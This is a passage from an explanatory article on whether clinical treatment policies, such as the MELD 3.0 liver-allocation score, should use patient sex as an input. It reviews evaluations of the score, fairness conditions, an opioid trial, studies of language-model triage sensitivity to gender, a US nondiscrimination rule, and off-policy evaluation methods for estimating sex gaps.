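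GEMA's developers carried out this comparison, so an independent one would be useful. Critics have also objected that the kidney estimate depends on a doctor's judgment of whether the patient has substantial fluid in the abdomen. The developers have since reported that the score predicts as well without that judgment (Rodríguez-Perálvarez, Gómez-Orellana and colleagues, 2026, *Excluding Ascites From the GEMA-Na Score Does Not Impact Outcome Predictions*).

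### After the United States changed the score

The United States began allocating livers by MELD 3.0 on 13 July 2023. The official evaluation, Plasencia's *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (2025), compares the year before the change with the year after it. SRTR, the US transplant registry, published a similar analysis in 2024. *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*, from the American liver specialists' association (AASLD), reports results from Kwong, another of the score's developers. UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, describes an evaluation of more than 22,000 candidates.

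In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) reach the most negative conclusion, that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap between women and men.

| Evaluation | Outcome | Women, before → after | Men, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasencia | Transplants per 100 person-years | 78.7 → 112.0 | 92.4 → 108.9 |
| UPMC | Transplant within 90 days | 46.0% → 50.6% | 51.7% → 53.8% |
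| Plasencia | Died or too ill, per 100 person-years | 19.5 → 20.6 | 16.9 → 17.2 |
| SRTR | Died or too ill, per 100 person-years | 20.6 → 19.6 | 17.8 → 17.5 |
| AASLD | Died or too ill within 90 days | 14.4% → 9.1% | 9.9% → 7.7% |
| UPMC | Survival at 90 days | 91.5% → 92.1% | 93.6% → 93.2% |
| Di Napoli and colleagues | Survival at 180 days | 92.9% → 92.3% | 93.9% → 92.8% |

Figures from Plasencia and UPMC show that women's access to transplants improved relative to men's, and SRTR and AASLD both report that transplant rates for women and men became equal. Men did not receive fewer transplants, because the supply of livers grew. Plasencia counted 27% more transplants in women and 6% more in men.

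The figures on deaths are less clear, but they are better than the title of Di Napoli and colleagues' paper suggests. In their data, the gap in survival shrank from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points because survival fell less for women than for men. (They describe the two periods they compared as 443 days each, but the dates they give make them about 324 and 417 days.) Only Plasencia found a wider gap in deaths, and the increases in the death rates were not statistically significant. The number of women who died or became too ill fell from 712 to 667, but the rate rose because women spent less time waiting in total. All these evaluations use much the same national records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

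Whether the improvement lasted is also uncertain. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, followed 60,159 candidates and found that women's chances of a transplant, or of being among the first five patients offered a liver, rose more than men's at first. ConsultantLive's *Liver Transplant Access in the MELD 3.0 Era* reports that the advantage then disappeared and the odds returned to their earlier levels. Perhaps women who were already waiting moved up the list all at once, and the effect faded after they received their livers. If so, figures for the first year would be too optimistic. UPMC, however, reports signs that the disparity was still shrinking in the later months.

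Body size still affected access to transplants in the first year of MELD 3.0, when patients no taller than 150 cm received them at three-quarters of the rate of those 176 cm or taller. The extra points for women may also be too few. *MELD 3.i*, by Tanaka, Lai and colleagues, updated the weights using data from 13,764 candidates who joined the list after the change. The weight for female sex went up and the weight for creatinine went down.

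### Risk of death and benefit from a transplant

MELD is not quite a treatment policy of the kind discussed so far, because it predicts what will happen to patients without a transplant, not how a transplant would change their survival. Kamath and Kim report that MELD is of little use for predicting deaths after surgery. They also cite a study in which patients with low scores were more likely to die with a transplant than without one, although the patients were not randomised. Moving a woman up the list could therefore bring forward an operation that she would do better to postpone.

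For sicker patients, a score that understates a woman's risk of dying without a transplant probably also understates how much she would benefit from one. In Germany, women and men survived about equally well in the first year after a transplant, and women did slightly better in the longer term. A woman and a man with the same risk without a transplant and similar prospects after one stand to gain about the same. But none of the transplant and death rates above measures a value gap or a gain gap, because both gaps would have to include survival before and after surgery.

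Livers are also scarce, so a correction that gives women more transplants leaves fewer for men. *Proposing a Sex-Adjusted Sodium-Adjusted MELD Score for Liver Transplant Allocation* simulated such a correction for 27,032 candidates. Women received 107 more transplants and men received 105 fewer. Deaths on the waiting list fell by 16 among women and rose by 10 among men. Total deaths within a year, including those after surgery, fell by 8 among women and by 5 among men. Differences this small could be due to chance in the simulation, but they give no sign that giving women 107 more transplants caused a similar number of deaths among men.

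## Whether the policy should be told the patient's sex

MELD 3.0 gives women extra points because one of its other inputs reads too low for them. Designers of a learned treatment policy must likewise choose whether to include sex as an input. The arguments for and against including it both rely on premises that are true in only some clinics.

### What sex can add

The case for including sex is that it can carry information the other inputs lack. Let S be the patient's sex and X the other inputs. A policy that may use both can pick, for every combination of the two, the treatment with the highest average reward. Its value for women is

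V(π* | women) = E[ maxₐ E[Y(a) | X, S = woman] | women ].

For women with a given X, the best policy that also uses sex picks the treatment with the highest average reward for them, so no policy that uses X alone can do better. The same is true for men, so in theory adding sex makes neither group worse off.

This result holds only if treatments are plentiful, the model is flexible enough to represent the best rule, and the average rewards are known accurately. It fails for donor livers because they are scarce. It can also fail when there are few records, as in the invented trial where using sex as an input tripled women's expected loss.

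Sex also adds nothing if the other inputs already capture whatever makes women and men respond differently. In the symptom example, adding sex, which is easy to record, helped women when the symptom wasn't one of the policy's inputs, but asking about the symptom would have helped them more.

### Which patients are alike?

The main objection to telling the policy a patient's sex is that it can then give different treatments to two patients who are otherwise the same. Almost everyone agrees that a clinic should treat like patients alike, but it is harder to agree on which patients are alike.

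In the symptom example, a policy whose only input is sex treats none of the 125 women. The 25 who have the symptom each miss a benefit of 2 points, and the other 100 each avoid a loss of 1. Compared with treating everybody, women gain 50 points in total, but a fifth of them are worse off. Any of those 25 could fairly complain that the clinic refused her a treatment it gave to men with the same symptom. Leaving sex out would get them treated, but it would harm four other women for each one it helped. Asking about the symptom is the only option that serves all the women.

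Creatinine is a different case. A man and a woman with the same reading look alike in the records but probably differ in kidney function, so a policy without sex as an input gives them the same treatment.

The objection is more convincing if "alike" means that two patients stand to gain the same amount from treatment. With that definition, it no longer rules out sex as an input. It still counts against using sex where the clinic could measure the benefit more directly, as in the symptom example, but it can support using sex where the same value of another input means something different in women and men.

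Another objection is that telling the policy the patient's sex may help one group at the other's expense. This can happen when a treatment is scarce. If a clinic has enough for every patient, it happens only when the model is too simple or the estimates are poor, and designers can test for the harm.

### Two conditions for using group membership

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose such a test. Their "fair use" conditions start from the idea that people who disclose personal information should get better predictions in return. Let R_g(h) be the expected error of model h for group g. Call the model trained without group membership h₀, and write h_g for the predictions that the personalised model gives to anyone who reports belonging to group g. The conditions are:

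- R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g. Each group does at least as well as it would under a model without the attribute.
- R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′. No group would do better by reporting another identity.

Designers can check both conditions by training one additional model without the attribute. For a treatment policy, the conditions compare policy value instead of error, and the inequalities reverse because higher value is better, whereas lower error is better.

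Suriyakumar and colleagues state that if a model meets these conditions, everyone does best by reporting their group truthfully. That follows only for people who know nothing relevant about themselves beyond their group. The symptom policy that uses sex meets both conditions. Women average 0 when the policy uses sex and −0.4 when it doesn't, men average 0.8 in both cases, and women who reported being men would average −0.4. But a woman who knows she has the symptom would gain 2 by reporting that she is male.

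The second condition also doesn't suit queues. Suriyakumar and colleagues assume that people want accurate predictions, but patients waiting for a liver want a high score. Under MELD 3.0, any man could move up the list by reporting that he was a woman, so the score fails the condition. That doesn't make the score unfair, because the points women receive correct a measurement problem that men don't have.

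### A model that got worse for older women

Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example in which personalisation fails the first condition. They used data on 1,152 people to train a logistic regression model that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They trained the model once without sex and age group as inputs, and once with both.

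| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding sex and age as inputs reduced the model's overall error by one percentage point and helped young women most, but it made predictions less accurate for women over 60 and men under 30.

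The harm amounts to about three more mistakes among the older women and one or two among the young men, counted on the same records that trained the model. In a separate experiment, Suriyakumar and colleagues held back a fifth of the records for testing. On these new patients, the overall improvement from including sex and age disappeared. The same kind of model was wrong for 34.2% of them with sex and age, 1.0 point more than without. No group did better, and one did 9.6 points worse.

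The problem arises because the model adds one fixed amount for being female and another for each age group, so it can't represent a combination of sex and age whose effect differs from the sum of the two. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented disease that affects all 25 young men and all 25 older women, but none of the 24 young women or 27 older men. A model without sex and age makes the fewest errors, 50, by predicting that nobody is ill.

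With sex and age, let c be the score for older men, y the amount added for being young and f the amount added for being female. A positive score means "ill". To be right about the other three groups, the model needs c < 0, c + y > 0 and c + f > 0. The score for young women is then

c + y + f = (c + y) + (c + f) − c,

which must be positive, because it adds two positive numbers and subtracts a negative one. The model therefore predicts that all 24 young women are ill. The total number of errors falls from 50 to 24, so training prefers this model, but every error is now about a young woman, and the simpler model made no errors about young women at all.

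A designer can fix this by giving each combination of sex and age its own term, or by training a separate model for each group. In the apnea data, separate models cut the overall test error to 26.2%, 7.0 points lower than the error of the model without sex and age. One group still did 7.8 points worse, perhaps because the smallest groups had fewer than fifty people each.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested six clinical datasets. In four of them, at least one group had a statistically significant violation of the conditions, measured by error rate, when group attributes were added in the standard way. This count needs checking against their published code, because the paper reverses the hypotheses for its test, so that a significant result as written would be evidence that a group had *gained*.

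They also found violations of the second condition. One model predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with kidney injury. Its error rate for men whose race the data listed as "other" would have been 5.6 points lower if those men had reported a different race.

All these figures measure prediction errors rather than treatment results. An error rate counts a missed case of apnea the same as a false alarm, although a missed case goes untreated and a false alarm may lead to a night in a sleep clinic. To apply the conditions to a treatment policy, an analyst would need the policy's value for each group, with and without sex as an input.

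### The opioid trial

Zhang and colleagues came closer to this in August 2026, with data on 207 patients over 12 weeks from PowerED, a trial of a program meant to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers while saving counsellors' time. Each week, the trial's algorithm chose between two kinds of automated call and a live call from a counsellor. The reward was 7 minus a risk score based on the patient's own report of how they used their medication.

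Zhang and colleagues trained new policies on these records. All the policies received the patient's weekly pain score and a score for how much pain interfered with daily life, and some also received the patient's sex. They then measured how far each policy was from counterfactual fairness by estimating the share of weekly decisions in which the recommendation would have been different had the patient been of the other sex.

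The measure was 0.66 with sex as an input and 0.06 without it. Two independent random picks from three equally likely options would also differ about two-thirds of the time, so adding sex greatly changed who got which call. Yet the estimated policy value was 57.49 in both cases.

These results don't establish that leaving out sex made the policy much fairer without making patients worse off. A policy that chose calls at random had an estimated value of 57.02, only 0.47 lower, and the standard deviation of these estimates was about 0.5. The value adds up future weekly rewards, with each week counting 10% less than the one before. The weights sum to 10, so the learned policies averaged about 5.75 a week and the random policy 5.70. The data barely separate a trained policy from random choice, and using sex could still have a modest benefit or harm.

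The standard deviation describes how much the estimates varied when Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with different random splits of the data. As in the chronic-pain experiment, the repetitions all drew on the same patients, and each one tested the policies on about 41 people.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a simulator to the PowerED data and trained policies on 1,000 simulated patients. In the simulator, the policy that used sex had a value of 40.22, the one without it 40.20 and the random policy 39.65, with standard deviations of only 0.02 to 0.03. Dropping sex removed about 5% of the improvement over random choice and lowered the fairness measure from 0.505 to 0.118. This is better evidence that sex added little, although the simulator was fitted to data from the same 207 people.

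The results were similar in a larger dataset of 1,565 American medical interns, where the policy decided each week whether to send each intern a notification meant to improve their mood. Leaving out sex reduced the measure from 0.14 to 0.07 and hardly changed the policy's estimated value (70.02 with sex, 69.97 without).

Both studies report values averaged over women and men together. A policy that moved live calls from women to men could have the same overall value as one that didn't, but a very different value gap. The results show how often sex changed the recommendation, but not which group benefited.

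### What remains after deleting the attribute

In the PowerED data, leaving out a patient's education, ethnicity or age had less effect than leaving out sex. The last column of the table shows the results of a method that adjusts the inputs instead of only deleting the attribute.

| Attribute | Used as an input | Left out | Adjusted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Education | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
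| Ethnicity | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Deleting sex from the inputs removed about nine-tenths of the measured unfairness, compared with a little over six-tenths for the other attributes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pain scores may be unrelated to sex in these data, so a policy that isn't given the patient's sex would have no way to infer it. They also cite research that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so a policy that isn't given their ethnicity could still underestimate their pain.

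The contrast is weaker in the simulator, where deleting sex removed 77% of the measured unfairness and deleting ethnicity removed 71%. Education still stood out, since deleting it removed only 40%. One small trial is too little evidence to assume that the influence of sex is easier to remove than that of ethnicity.

The adjustment method uses each patient's rank within their own sex. Suppose a woman rates her pain at 6, which is the 75th percentile among women, and the 75th percentile among men is 5. The method estimates that she would have answered 5 as a man, and it gives the policy both numbers, 6 and 5. A man who answers 5 is also at the 75th percentile for his sex, so the policy receives the same pair of numbers for him and has to treat the two patients alike.

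For later weeks, the method compares each patient with others of the same sex who had the same previous scores and treatment. It repeats the calculation with the estimated scores for the other sex, so the adjustment carries forward from week to week. The method also estimates what each reward in the training data would have been for each sex and averages the estimates, weighted by each sex's share of the patients. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the policy on the adjusted records.

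The method assumes that a patient would keep the same rank if their sex were different, which nobody can check directly. It also requires the clinic to record each patient's sex, which determines the ranking to use. In the PowerED data, applying the method to sex did slightly worse than deleting the sex column. Zhang and colleagues think errors in estimating the ranks may have outweighed the gain from removing the little unfairness that was left.

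Whether the adjustment benefits patients depends on why women's and men's values differ. Comparing each woman with other women corrects a misleading measurement if women have lower creatinine because they have less muscle. But if women report more pain because they are in more pain, the same adjustment hides a real difference in need. A woman who reports 6 would get the same call as a man who reports 5, although she may need the counsellor more. Counterfactual fairness treats both cases the same way unless the analyst decides that some effects of sex should count.

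### When the input is free text

Sex is easy to leave out when it has its own column in a table. It is harder to leave out when a language model advises on treatment from a patient's message or a doctor's notes, because sex can show in pronouns, in words such as "wife", and perhaps in the way the patient writes.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, tested four language models on 100 medical cases. They edited each case to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to change the tone, and excluded cases where gender was medically relevant. The models and a panel of 36 medical students then answered three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test, referral or other resource. They concluded that the models were more sensitive than people to both gender and tone.

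The evidence for this is weaker than it seems because the paper measures stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the edited one. A model that says yes to 2% of cases and never changes its answer scores 0.10, lower than the 0.19 scored by a person who says yes to half the cases and changes their answer on a fifth of them. The models in the study almost always recommended tests or referrals and almost never recommended managing at home, so they could score lower than the students without being less consistent.

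A larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by counting right and wrong answers. It compared ten physicians with five language models from 2024 and 2025. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case. The table shows how often answers were correct on the question of whether the patient should see a clinician in person.

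| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians with the original notes, but less accurate than them once the patient's gender was changed. For most of the models, removing gender was no safer than swapping it, so deleting words like "she" and "woman" from the notes to make the advice fairer could have made it worse.

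Some of the decline may have nothing to do with gender. Another language model rewrote the cases, and the study had no comparison in which that model rewrote them without changing gender or tone. If the rewriting itself caused part of the decline, that could explain why swapping gender and removing it gave similar results.

To check whether the edits had accidentally changed the clinical content, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over all the edits to gender and tone, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek.

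Small changes in tone mattered too. The editing model added words such as "really" and "very" to the patient's message in one version, and "maybe" or "I think" in another. Among the cases where the physicians' view didn't change, the hedged wording reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6% on whether the patient needed a visit. *Sense and Sensitivity* did not test whether women and men describe their symptoms differently, but if they do on average, a model could give them different advice even when their messages don't state their gender.

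*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 102 medical questions to measure how often a model's rate of "yes" answers differed significantly between users whose wording signalled different identities. Deleting an input column cannot remove this signal, because it is in the same words that describe the symptoms.

These results do not establish that language models give women worse advice than men. Gourabathina and colleagues found that most differences in accuracy between cases originally about women and cases originally about men were not significant. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate about in-person visits for the cases originally about women. That difference remained after the swap, when those cases described men, so it probably came from their medical content and not from the patient's stated gender. Newer models may be more consistent than the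 five in the study.

### The US rule on tools that use sex

American law doesn't forbid a treatment policy from using the patient's sex, but it imposes extra duties on clinics whose tools do. These duties come from 45 CFR 92.210, which implements the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination in health care. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the rule's general prohibition, which bars covered health programs from discriminating by sex, among other characteristics, through the tools they use to support decisions about patients.

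Two further duties apply to tools with inputs that measure sex, race, colour, national origin, age or disability. HHS, the US health department, explains in a letter that health programs must take reasonable steps to identify the risk of discrimination from such tools and to reduce it. According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), they had 300 days from 5 July 2024 to comply, or until 1 May 2025. The rule covers programs that receive money from the department, and it applies to non-automated tools, such as printed scoring charts, as well as to neural networks.

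These duties depend on a tool's inputs, regardless of how much women and men benefit from it. A hospital could avoid them by deleting sex (and any other listed characteristic) from the inputs, even if women then did worse, as they do in the symptom example. The general prohibition would still apply, but nobody would have to look for the harm in advance. It is unclear whether a doctor's note that mentions "a 60-year-old woman" counts as an input that measures sex.

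The rule was still in the federal code on 16 July 2026. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a later final rule that removes disparate impact as a basis for finding discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin but not sex, so this change does not by itself end the duties for tools that use sex. It may still signal that the department will be less willing to treat unequal results as discrimination against women without evidence of intent.

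## Estimating the gap from records of past care

A hospital can check whether a policy is likely to serve women worse than men before it treats anyone by that policy. The method is off-policy evaluation: from records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way, an analyst estimates how such patients would have fared under the policy. To learn what an input does, the analyst needs estimates for at least two policies:

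1. Choose the gap that matters for the decision (value, gain or shortfall) and the input sets to compare, before looking at any results.
2. Divide the patients at random into a training group and a test group, keeping all of a patient's visits together.
3. In the training group, learn one policy for each input set, with the same reward, learning method and permitted rules.
4. Also in the training group, fit a model of how clinicians chose treatments and a model of how patients fare under each treatment. Both use every recorded fact that influenced the choice.
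5. In the test group, estimate each policy's value for women and for men.
6. Subtract to get each policy's gap, and subtract one gap from the other to get the input effect.
7. Repeat the estimates on resampled patients to see how uncertain they are.

### Weighting by the chance of treatment

Suppose a policy recommends the long session to four women with identical records, and clinicians gave it to one of them. Such women had a one-in-four chance of getting it. Only this woman's reward, 0.50, shows what the policy would have achieved, so the analyst counts her four times, once for herself and once for each of the three others. This is inverse-propensity weighting. For all n women in the test group, the estimate is

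V̂(π | women) = (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} Yᵢ / e(Aᵢ, Hᵢ).

Aᵢ is the treatment woman i received, Yᵢ is her reward, and Xᵢ contains the inputs the policy uses. The term 1{...} equals 1 if she received what the policy recommends and 0 otherwise. Hᵢ is everything on record that could have influenced her treatment, which may include much more than Xᵢ. The propensity, e(Aᵢ, Hᵢ), is the probability that a patient with record Hᵢ would get treatment Aᵢ. For the four women, the estimate is (0.50/0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.50.

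The weights give the right answer on average because the propensity cancels. Among women with record H, a share e receive the recommended treatment, and each of them has a weight of 1/e:

E[1{A = π(X)} Y / e(A, H) | H] = e × E[Y(π(X)) | H] / e = E[Y(π(X)) | H].

Averaging over women's records gives V(π | women). This calculation assumes overlap and that, among patients with the same record, clinicians' choices were independent of how the patients would respond to treatment.

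### Adding a prediction

Three of the four women count as zero in this estimate and the other counts as 2.0, although no reward in the pain clinic can exceed 1. Estimates of this kind therefore vary a lot from sample to sample. The doubly robust estimator, which Nordland and Holst (2022), in *Policy Learning with the polle package*, provide as free software, starts with a prediction for every patient and uses the weights only to correct it:

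V̂(π | women) = (1/n) Σ [ m(π(Xᵢ), Hᵢ) + (1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / e(Aᵢ, Hᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m(Aᵢ, Hᵢ)) ].

Here m(a, H) is the reward the outcome model predicts for a patient with record H under treatment a. If the model predicts 0.40 for the long session, the woman who had that session scores 0.40 + (0.50 − 0.40)/0.25 = 0.80, and the other three score 0.40 each. The average is still 0.50, but it depends much less on one patient.

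The name comes from what happens when a model is wrong. Write e* and m* for the true propensity and the true average reward of the recommended treatment. The average error for patients with record H is then

(1 − e*/e) × (m − m*),

which is zero if either model is right. If both are slightly wrong, so that the first factor is 0.1 and the second 0.05, the error is only 0.005. This helps women when they are a minority in the records. An outcome model fitted mostly to men may predict women's rewards badly, but with correct propensities the estimate for women is still right on average.

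A single division into training and test groups wastes data. Nordland and Holst instead split the patients into several parts, train the policy and both models on all but one part, and score the patients in the part left out. They repeat this with a different part left out each time until every patient has a score, a technique called cross-fitting. The result is the value of the learned policies, not of the best possible policy. They consider this number more useful because nobody will put the best possible policy into practice.

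Similar scores can train the policies in the first place. For a choice between treating and not treating, Athey and Wager give each patient a doubly robust score for the benefit of treatment:

Γᵢ = m(1, Hᵢ) − m(0, Hᵢ) + (Aᵢ − e(Hᵢ)) / (e(Hᵢ)(1 − e(Hᵢ))) × (Yᵢ − m(Aᵢ, Hᵢ)),

where e(Hᵢ) is the probability of treatment. The computer then looks for the permitted rule that treats patients with high scores and leaves out those with low ones. Because the scores come from the full record, the analyst can compute them once and repeat the search with each input set. The policies then differ only in their inputs.

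### A dropped input must stay in the models

Deleting an input's column from the data removes it from the propensity and outcome models as well as from the policy. If clinicians used that input to choose treatments, leaving it out of those models can bias the comparison.

In the invented pain clinic, 60% of the women and 20% of the men missed their step goal on most days. Suppose therapists gave the recorded call to 70% of the patients who met the goal and 10% of those who missed it. They gave the short session to 10% of patients whether or not they met the goal, and the long session to everyone else. With unlimited records, the estimates for two simple policies are as follows.

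| Policy | Step goal in the models | Women | Men | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded call for everyone | Yes | 0.380 | 0.460 | −0.080 |
| Recorded call for everyone | No | 0.465 | 0.493 | −0.028 |
| Short session for everyone | Yes or no | 0.424 | 0.468 | −0.044 |

The call is worse than the short session for both women and men, and its gap is nearly twice as large. Models that leave out the step goal make the call look better for both and its gap look smaller.

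The mistake arises because most patients who had the call had met their goal, and such patients do well whatever they get. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, give a formula for the bias. For patients with inputs v and treatment a, it is

b(v) = Σ μ(v, z) × [p(z | v, a) − p(z | v)],

where z is the dropped input, μ(v, z) is the average reward under treatment a, and the sum runs over the values of z. Among women who had the call, 17.6% had missed their goal, compared with 60% of all women. The bias for women is therefore 0.30 × (0.176 − 0.6) + 0.50 × (0.824 − 0.4) = 0.085. For men it is only 0.033, because fewer men missed the goal and so the men who had the call were more like men in general.

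Coston and colleagues call this situation, in which recorded facts influenced past decisions but the finished rule cannot use them, runtime confounding. Guessing the missing input from the others doesn't remove the bias. To correct for it, they estimate outcomes from the full record, then predict those estimates from the permitted inputs alone. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) follows the same order. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) adds the case where a second site wants to use the rule but can't measure everything the first site recorded.

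If doctors gave women less intensive care than men with the same symptoms, sex also belongs in both models, even when the policy is not allowed to use it.

### Where two policies disagree

Policies trained with different input sets often agree on most patients, and a patient on whom they agree would fare the same under both. For policies A and B, the difference in women's value is therefore

(share of women on whom A and B disagree) × (average benefit of B's choice over A's for those women).

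Suppose policies A and B disagree on 20% of women and 5% of men, and B's choice is better by 0.3 in each of these cases. Moving from A to B raises women's value by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and men's by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so the value gap changes by 0.045. This is larger than any change Gajane and colleagues found between their six input sets. But their data cover only about 21 women, so the policies would disagree on about four of them.

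Even the records of those four women are not all informative. If clinicians gave the three treatments equally often, one or two of the women would have received the treatment that B recommends, one or two the treatment that A recommends, and perhaps one the third treatment. The whole estimate for women would then be a comparison of one or two people with one or two others. The outcome model can predict the missing outcomes, but only by using data from patients on whom the policies agree, most of whom are men.

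Counting the disagreements before estimating anything is worthwhile. The count requires no outcome data, and if only four women are involved, a doctor can read their notes.

Evaluating both policies on the same patients also removes much of the noise from the estimated difference between them, because a patient who had an unusually good week raises both estimates. Suppose each policy's estimated value for women has a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of the difference would be 0.071 if the estimates came from separate samples, but only 0.016 if they came from the same women and had a correlation of 0.95.

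### Resampling patients, not visits

The analyst can use the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in the gap. The computer randomly draws women from the data with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, so some women appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for men and recalculates the gap. After about 2,000 repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

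Resampling has to draw whole patients, keeping all of each patient's visits together. Drawing visits separately would treat ten weekly visits from one woman as if they came from ten women. If half the variation in weekly rewards is between patients, 210 weekly visits from 21 women give about as much information about women's average reward as one visit from each of 38 women. An interval based on resampled visits would then be less than half as wide as it should be.

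An interval of this kind holds the trained policies fixed. Another set of patients might have led to different policies, and the analyst has to retrain the policies on every resample to include that uncertainty. All copies of a patient must then stay on the same side of the training-test split, or the test data would include people from the training data.

### Gains, and a table without usual care

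Women's average reward in the records shows how they fared under usual care. The analyst can therefore estimate women's gain by averaging (wᵢ − 1)Yᵢ over the women, where wᵢ is the inverse-propensity weight (1/e for a woman who had the recommended treatment and 0 for the others). *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar estimator for treatments that involve several decisions in a row. In one of the paper's simulations, a new sepsis treatment policy was better than the old one on average but worse for people with diabetes.

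They also evaluated a policy on records of real intensive-care patients with sepsis. The policy used 12 of the 44 recorded features, which did not include sex, while their estimate of what clinicians would do compared patients on all 44. The new policy appeared to raise the chance of survival by 2.43 percentage points. However, the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², was only 146.8, because a few patients had most of the weight. The training set alone had 14,971 patients, 44% of them women. If women also had 44% of the weight, an estimate for them would be about as precise as one from 64 patients.

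We can learn little about a policy from a gap in value unless we compare it with usual care. In *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) used records of 168,126 patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. Their policy helps care coordinators choose among nine actions, which include ways of contacting a patient and referrals to specialised services. Emergency visits and hospital stays count as negative rewards.

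| | Patients | Average return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 95,832 | −0.1844 | −0.1862 to −0.1824 |
| Men | 72,294 | −0.1948 | −0.1971 to −0.1925 |

Women did better by 0.0104. Basu and colleagues resampled episodes of care instead of patients, so the intervals may be too narrow, but the difference is about seven standard errors and chance is an unlikely explanation. (They also counted patients of unknown sex as men.)

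Suppose these were the values of the new policy. If the values under usual care were −0.180 for women and −0.205 for men, women would lose 0.004 under the new policy and men would gain 0.010. If they were −0.195 and −0.197, women would gain 0.011 and men would gain 0.002. The table is consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the new policy would leave women worse off than usual care.

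Basu and colleagues' table probably doesn't describe the new policy. They write that they aggregated returns by subgroup, which suggests that they averaged what happened to patients under the care they actually received. Women may have had better returns because they were less ill to begin with. Basu and colleagues call the table a descriptive audit and make no causal claim from it.

### Testing whether personalising helps

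There is little reason to argue about a policy's inputs if the policy does no better than giving everyone the same treatment. Li and Brunskill's test, published in July 2026, checks whether it does better. The test estimates the value of a personalised policy minus the value of the best single treatment, using the difference between two doubly robust scores for each patient.

The data have to serve several purposes, so Li and Brunskill divide the patients into six parts. They use three to learn the policy and pick the best single treatment, two to fit the outcome and propensity models, and one to calculate the scores. They then rotate the roles of the parts, repeat the procedure with many random divisions, and combine the results.

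The depression trial shows why the repetition matters. Li and Brunskill's own test found no significant benefit there. They also tried two simpler methods, which divide the data only once, on 100 random divisions of the 647 patients. One method, which trains on half the patients and tests on the other half, found a significant benefit in 8% of the divisions, and an established alternative did so in 7%. These are probably false alarms, since two earlier analyses of the trial also found no sign of a benefit. At a rate of 8%, an analyst who tried ten divisions would have a 57% chance of finding at least one "significant" benefit to report.

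Testing on a single division of the data can also miss a benefit. Li and Brunskill took data on 10,214 people from a trial of Job Corps, a US job-training program, and altered the wages of 18- and 19-year-olds so that the program harmed them. Personalising by age was then worth about $10 a week per person, but the train-and-test method missed this benefit in 11% of divisions. The policy could use only age, while the data for the outcome model also included gender, race and education, as the rule about dropped inputs requires.

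The test is for the whole population, so a significant result could come entirely from men, and a benefit for women could disappear in the average. Li and Brunskill mention a treatment that helps women exactly as much as it harms men. On average it is no better or worse than no treatment, so there is no single best option. Their mathematical guarantees don't cover this case, although a policy with sex as an input would do a lot of good in it.

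To apply the test by gender, an analyst could average the same scores separately for women and men. The average for women would estimate how much they gain from the policy compared with the single treatment, and the difference between the two averages would indicate whether men gain more. The analyst has to specify the single treatment, since the best one for everybody may not be the best for women. If a second policy replaced the single treatment, the same formula would estimate an input effect. However, the test relies on large-sample theory, and 21 women are far too few for it.

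### Measures that depend on who would respond

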